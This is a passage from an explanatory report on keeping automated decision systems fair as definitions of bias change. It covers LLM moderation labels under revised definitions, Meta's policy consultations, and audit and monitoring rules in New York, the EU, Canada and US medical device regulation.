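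Although at least 95% of all labels stayed the same across definitions, the number of texts labelled hateful ranged from about 2 to 17 out of 600 for Gemma and from 4 to 20 for Sonnet. A platform that removed every post its model labelled hateful could therefore remove several times as many under one definition as under another. These counts are tiny, so the question needs a test on a few thousand borderline posts, preferably ones that use reclaimed slurs or new insults.

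### New rule or old notion?

For protest, the same study includes a real revision. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, tightened its definition between 2021 and 2024 so that labour strikes and strikers' pickets no longer count. The three models applied both editions to 3,249 texts:

| | Gemma | Qwen | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled as protests, 2021 edition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
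| Texts labelled as protests, 2024 edition | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Changed from protest to not a protest | 264 | 284 | 309 |
| Changed from not a protest to protest | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| All labels that changed | 9.7% | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Labels that changed after a mere rewording | 5.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The last two rows are uncomfortably close. A real revision changed only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as many labels as a rewording did, compared with ratios of 3.9 to 7.0 for competing definitions of protest. The comparison is approximate because the rewordings were of two other protest definitions. The direction of the changes is more convincing, because changes from protest to not a protest outnumbered the reverse by more than twenty to one in every model, which random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to produce.

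Totals can hide most of these changes. Sonnet's share of protests fell by only 1.7 points, or about 55 texts, although a net 295 texts went from protest to not a protest. The difference must come from a net 240 or so texts that moved from undecided to protest. A stricter rule doesn't explain why those texts should now count as protests.

Mamaev and colleagues have other evidence that the models understood their instructions. Gemma and Qwen answered at least 94% of questions about the rules correctly, and in four cases that the researchers describe in detail, all three models named the exact clause that ruled a text out. But the models' labels were sometimes logically inconsistent. One definition of assassination differed from another only in requiring the attack to succeed, so every text that met the stricter definition should also have met the looser one. Of the texts that the models labeled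 as meeting the stricter definition, they labeled between 4.5% and 9.6% as not meeting the looser one.

The researchers also cite an experiment by He and colleagues, who paired category names with the wrong definitions. Every method they tried then scored below 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a familiar name can outweigh the definition beside it. An operator whose new definition of "harassment" departs from the everyday meaning might do better to give the category a neutral name, such as "category 7". The researchers did not compare the three models' labels with correct answers, so their own study shows that definitions influence the labels but not whether the labels are right.

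### Models built to read a policy

Some developers train models specifically to follow whatever policy they receive. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a small moderation model trained on examples in which the same post can break one policy and comply with another. The model therefore can't succeed by memorising a verdict for each post and has to read the policy. They report that it was at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the model, and the larger models date from 2025 or earlier.

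They argue that giving a policy to an ordinary language model isn't enough, because earlier research found that small changes in phrasing led to inconsistent decisions. Many moderation models can't take a new policy at all. Of the systems they surveyed, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's ShieldGemma used fixed categories, so adding one meant retraining. Others are partly adaptable. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 4 with the rules of the social network Bluesky instead of the list of harms its developer trained it on. It also tests Shieldstral, whose developer trained it to accept changing policies, by asking it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm in Bluesky's rules.

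Splitting the definition into questions can also make it easier to revise. In *xList-Hate* (2026), Girón, Miralles and colleagues have a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile. A short decision tree then combines the answers into a verdict. If a new law protects another group, a platform rewrites one question. If the public becomes less tolerant of insults that fall short of threats, the platform changes the tree and can apply it to stored answers without running the language model again. The method was usually less accurate than a fully trained model on data like that model's training data, but it held up better on datasets whose creators defined hate speech differently. It still needs some labelled examples to fit the tree.

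*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes replacing the written rule with a library of decided cases. The model and its instructions stay fixed, and moderators change the policy by updating the cases. This suits standards that people find easier to apply than to put into words. After a definition changes, however, someone still has to relabel the library by deciding which precedents no longer hold.

### Asking the people affected

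An organisation may keep perfect records and use a model that follows instructions, and still have a definition that seems biased to the people it affects. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had this problem with its rule for "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* explains that the company treated the word as praise when it referred to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. Meta acknowledged that communities use the word in different ways and that it might be removing posts not meant to support terrorism.

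In February 2023, Meta asked the Oversight Board, a body that reviews its moderation decisions, to choose among three options. The Board collected public comments and published its opinion in March 2024. It found the blanket ban unnecessary and disproportionate, and warned in *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities* that censorship can marginalise whole populations without making anyone safer. SMEX (2024), a digital rights group in Beirut, saw the influence of the public comments in the result, and Access Now's *A step in the right direction* described the old rule as a problem of equality as well as free expression.

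Consultation led Meta to change its rule, which now allows the word unless the post shows signs of violence or praises a dangerous person or group. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that, after the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The figure doesn't show how many of the extra posts Meta would previously have wrongly removed, or whether more harmful posts got through. News events may also explain some of the increase. The opinion alone took over a year, and the old rule stayed in force during that time.

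Companies have also consulted the public about language models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of sensitive requests. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As a result, OpenAI clarified some passages of the Model Spec in September 2025, postponed other changes and rejected some.

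The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI selected the requests, every participant had to read English, and the model that applied the Spec had learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether its revisions matched what they wanted.

### When the public is divided

The "shaheed" consultation ended in broad agreement among the groups that commented publicly, but Meta's next consultation, on the word "Zionist", did not. Meta's hate speech policy protects Jewish and Israeli people but not supporters of a political movement, and "Zionist" can refer to either. According to Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’*, the company consulted 145 academics and representatives of civil society. In July 2024 it decided to remove dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm and denials of existence aimed at "Zionists" where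 the word stands for Jews or Israelis. The Palestinian group 7amleh, Jewish Voice for Peace and others objected in *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern over Meta’s Updated Hate Speech Policy* (2024) that the change would further conflate a political ideology with Jewish identity. Meta acknowledged that there is no global consensus on what the word means, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta to remove content targeting ‘Zionists’ with antisemitic tropes*.

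Consulting more people would not have settled this, because each side thought the other's preferred rule harmed a protected group. The company had to choose. In the *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020), Noble and Roberts argue that technology companies should not be left to regulate themselves on such questions, and call for independent research centres. In the same issue, Sylvester and Raff defend acting in good faith before the philosophical debate is over, because doing nothing keeps a status quo that is probably unfair. Both points seem partly right. The company can't wait for consensus, but it can publish the reasons for its choice and let an independent body review them.

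Sometimes the organisation doesn't have to choose a single definition of bias. Online communities can each set their own policy for the same filter, and OpenAI has raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults for its models. This doesn't work for decisions about jobs or loans, because a firm can't assess each applicant by the definition of fairness they prefer.

Following public opinion also puts minorities at risk. Suppose a rule harms a group that makes up 2% of the population. A representative survey of 1,000 people includes about 20 of its members, and if all 20 object while everyone else approves, the survey shows 98% support. Opinion can also turn against a group that the definition previously protected. An organisation can reduce the risk by consulting affected groups and reporting their answers separately, and by ruling that survey results cannot change some protections.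 OpenAI does something similar when it treats public input as less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. But giving every affected group a veto would have left Meta with no rule on "Zionist", so somebody still has to weigh the objections.

The law requires some measures against bias and forbids others, whatever the public thinks. A firm in Illinois can't drop its test for unequal effects just because its customers no longer care about it, and an American employer can't adjust test scores by race even if every applicant would approve.

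### Comparing results after a change

A new definition breaks the series of results that monitoring depends on. Suppose the platform in the relabelling example retrains its filter on the new labels and cuts the gap in false positive rates to 8 points. Its last report under the old definition showed no gap, so the filter appears to have become less fair. Testing the old filter on the new labels corrects the impression:

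| Filter and labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|
| Old filter, old labels | 0 points |
| Old filter, new labels | 27 points |
| New filter, new labels | 8 points |

The new definition revealed a gap of 27 points, and retraining removed 19 of them. To make this calculation, the platform must have kept the old filter, the posts and both sets of labels.

The reverse error, judging an older model by newer rules, is just as easy to make. In March 2026, OpenAI published a chart showing that newer models comply better with the Model Spec, and said that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by rules written after their release. Also scoring each model under the rules in force when it was released would show how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from changes in the rules.

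## Rules and routines for reviewing, auditing and retiring systems

OpenAI published its comparison of old and new models by choice. For some other systems, governments require checks after launch, and they do it in very different ways:

| Rule | Trigger and interval | What is tested | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Use of a hiring or promotion tool; the audit must be less than a year old | Selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and by both combined | The public, on the employer's website | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |
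| EU AI Act, for "high-risk" systems | Monitoring throughout the system's life, from December 2027 at the earliest | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | The provider, and authorities on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Launch, a change in function or scope, and scheduled reviews | Data and model before launch, outcomes afterwards | The public sees the impact assessment | No fines, only measures within government |
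| US rules on planned changes to medical devices | A change the manufacturer wants to make | Whatever the approved plan specifies | The regulator approves the plan in advance | Selling a device with an unauthorised significant change is unlawful |

### The yearly audit of hiring tools in New York

New York City's law took effect in July 2023. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool's score and the interview equally therefore needs no audit. An employer that uses a checklist whose points people set by hand doesn't need one either, because the rule covers only tools in which a computer helped choose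 the inputs or their weights.

For each group, an independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio. If the hypothetical hiring firm were in New York, its ratio for women would have fallen from 1 at launch to 0.8 ten years later. The audits would have recorded the decline, but the firm could have published them and kept using the system.

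Some tools only score applicants and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median may be far from the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the selection rates are 13% for men and 7% for women, a ratio of 0.54.

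The audit must be recent, but the rule sets no age limit for the data in it. Most of the data can also come from other employers, as long as the employer contributes its own. If a firm selects 50% of men and 30% of its 1,000 female applicants, its ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. If the audit pools those women with 49,000 female applicants to other employers, who were selected at 47.5%, and the rate for men stays at 50%, the published ratio is 0.94.

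So the law can help detect some effects of outdated data, mainly when a large employer audits its own recent decisions. It would not have exposed the firm's treatment of applicants over fifty, because it doesn't cover age.

New York City's audit rule can adapt to one kind of change in definitions. The city took its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers reported the make-up of their workforce. If the federal government had added a category to the form, the city's audits would have had to include it. But on 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the reporting requirement, which dated from 1966 (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*). The city's rule still defines a category as one that employers are "required" to report on that form. A court might decide that the old categories still apply, but the city would be safer writing its own list.

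### Evidence from published audits and an official review

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every New York audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools.

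A 2024 successor could be found for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the missing reports may not have been due yet, and some employers may have stopped using the tool. But several of the new audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, so readers would have needed a saved copy to see whether a ratio was falling.

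The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it. Reports also lacked version numbers, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a year-to-year change came from the applicants or from a new model.

The quality of the calculations varied too:

- Just over half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. With many small groups in each audit, some of these could be chance.
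- In 54% of the audits, some of which also had a ratio below 0.8, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants. In at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the ratios come out near 1 whatever the real tool does.

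In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all rejected women, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the audits that disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios would fall below 0.8 in the worst case. That share was 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex. The researchers acknowledge that the 70% figure is a bound rather than an estimate.

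The New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible for New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that when the staff called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints, but the Comptroller's audit ended too early to show whether they have worked.

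### The EU's delayed duties and its exemption for old systems

The EU AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must train such a system on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will be used on, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. They must also monitor the performance of all high-risk systems for as long as they are in use.

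Most of this was due to apply in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates the monitoring duty for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2026. The new regulation did not postpone the article that contains this duty, but it did postpone the article that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duty before those provisions apply. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

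Once these duties apply, they could do more than New York's law to help detect outdated data, because the provider has to check whether the whole system still meets the requirements. They could also help providers respond to changes in the legal definition of bias. The Act refers to discrimination prohibited under EU law, so if the EU protects another group, providers will also have to look for bias against that group. A change in public opinion or professional standards does not expand this duty.

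The largest gap is that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the Act sets no deadline for private firms. A hiring model launched in 2020 and never changed could therefore run for decades without the Act's monitoring, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The exemption also discourages firms from fixing old models, because a firm that retrains its model takes on all the new duties if retraining counts as a significant change.

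Another part of the regulation, already in force, makes testing easier. It lets organisations use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in any AI system, if no other data would do and they meet strict safeguards. (Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under this rule.) They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Deletion protects privacy, but an organisation that wants to repeat the test five years later, or to find the people an earlier version harmed, may no longer know who belonged to which group.

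### Canada's reviews

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support decisions about people. Departments must test the data and the model for bias before launch and monitor the outcomes afterward. The directive covers outdated data more explicitly than the other rules do, because it also requires departments to make sure the data are up to date.

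The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) requires each department to revise its published impact assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. A court ruling on discrimination changes neither, so it would not trigger a revision before the next scheduled review. Each department sets its own schedule, so the wait could be long.

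The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) also called for a review of the directive itself every six months after April 2019. On that schedule, the government would have completed about eleven reviews by November 2024, but it was on its fourth. Six months was probably too ambitious, since consulting on a change and drafting it can easily take longer.

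There is less evidence on whether departments comply. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials proposed that a senior official sign a report confirming that a system meets the directive and send a summary to the Secretariat before launch. The stated goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat had not been able to verify it well until then.

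### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement discourages frequent retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

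FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their risks. A plan might allow yearly retraining on data from recent patients if the new version catches at least 85% of cases.

This makes outdated data easier to fix, but a plan doesn't oblige the manufacturer to retrain. A plan that tests only overall sensitivity can also let through an update that harms one group. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 86% to 90% for men and lowers it from 86% to 80% for women. With ten male cases for every female one, overall sensitivity rises to 89%, so the update passes. A separate minimum for each group would prevent this. If the profession adopts a new measure of fairness after approval, the plan's tests will still use the old one until the manufacturer asks the FDA to change the plan.

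### Routines inside an organisation

None of these rules covers every system or every kind of change, so an organisation needs its own routine. The routine starts with a list of the systems in use, including formulas in spreadsheets. Even governments struggle to compile a complete list. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, so a tool that an agency forgets to report may get no review.

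Each system on the list needs a named owner. Over ten or twenty years most owners will change jobs, so it is safer to attach the duty to a post and record each handover. The owner then needs both fixed review dates and events that bring a review forward:

| Trigger | What the owner checks |
|---|---|
| A new census or regional survey | Whether the training data still resemble the population |
| A court ruling or new law | Which groups, inputs and measures the fairness test should use |
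| New official demographic categories | Past results under the old and new categories |
| A new model version from the supplier | The full launch tests, before switching over |
| A monitoring alarm or a cluster of complaints | Whether to pause the system |
| The yearly date, even if nothing has happened | The age of the data, and whether anyone still needs the system |

Reviews on fixed dates catch slow changes that never produce a single striking event. Reviews triggered by events, such as a new law, can start without waiting for the next fixed date. Each year the hiring firm's model rejects 100 of 200 suitable applicants over fifty. It would reject 25 if it accepted them at the same rate as younger people, so 75 miss out on a job offer because of the difference. If Parliament makes age a protected characteristic in February and the firm's next review is in January, about 69 suitable people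 will miss out during the eleven-month wait.

Many organisations buy their models and can't retrain them, so their contracts should state the dates of the training data and require a version number, notice before any change, and access for testing. The contract should also say how soon the supplier must update the model after a change in the law, and who pays. From December 2027 the EU will require written agreements between the developer of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, with fines for breaches. That requirement won't cover an employer that buys a finished hiring tool, so the employer has to negotiate its own terms. It also shouldn't rely on the supplier's audit alone, which DLA Piper warns may not comply with the New York law.

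The owner can pause a system only if something can take its place. Canada's directive requires contingency plans for high-impact systems. The hiring firm would need 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time, to read 2,000 applications by hand at 15 minutes each. The firm should know in advance who would read them, and should test those reviewers' decisions for bias too.

Before the firm spends money on repairs that it would be reluctant to write off, it should also decide under what conditions it would retire the model. It might retire the model if two successive updates miss the fairness tolerance, if nobody can supply newer data, or if the law bans an input that the model can't work without.

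Organizations should keep some records when they retire a system. New York requires employers to keep an audit summary online for only six months after they last use a tool, but a later correction may require much older records. In the kidney case, some eligible patients missed out on the correction because their old test results were missing.

### The price of withdrawing a method

The US Employment Service, for example, had no replacement ready for its race-adjusted test scores. In 1990, four years after the Justice Department threatened to sue, the Labor Department proposed suspending the whole test for two years while it did more research. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of the study at $6 million, or about $10 for each of the 600,000 applicants who took the test each year. Congress banned the adjustment in November 1991, before a two-year study could have finished.

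The ban also hurt Black applicants wherever an agency kept the test, because the agency had to go back to unadjusted scores. This brought back the problem the adjustment was meant to solve. The study of carpenters had found that good Black workers failed the unadjusted test more often than good white workers.
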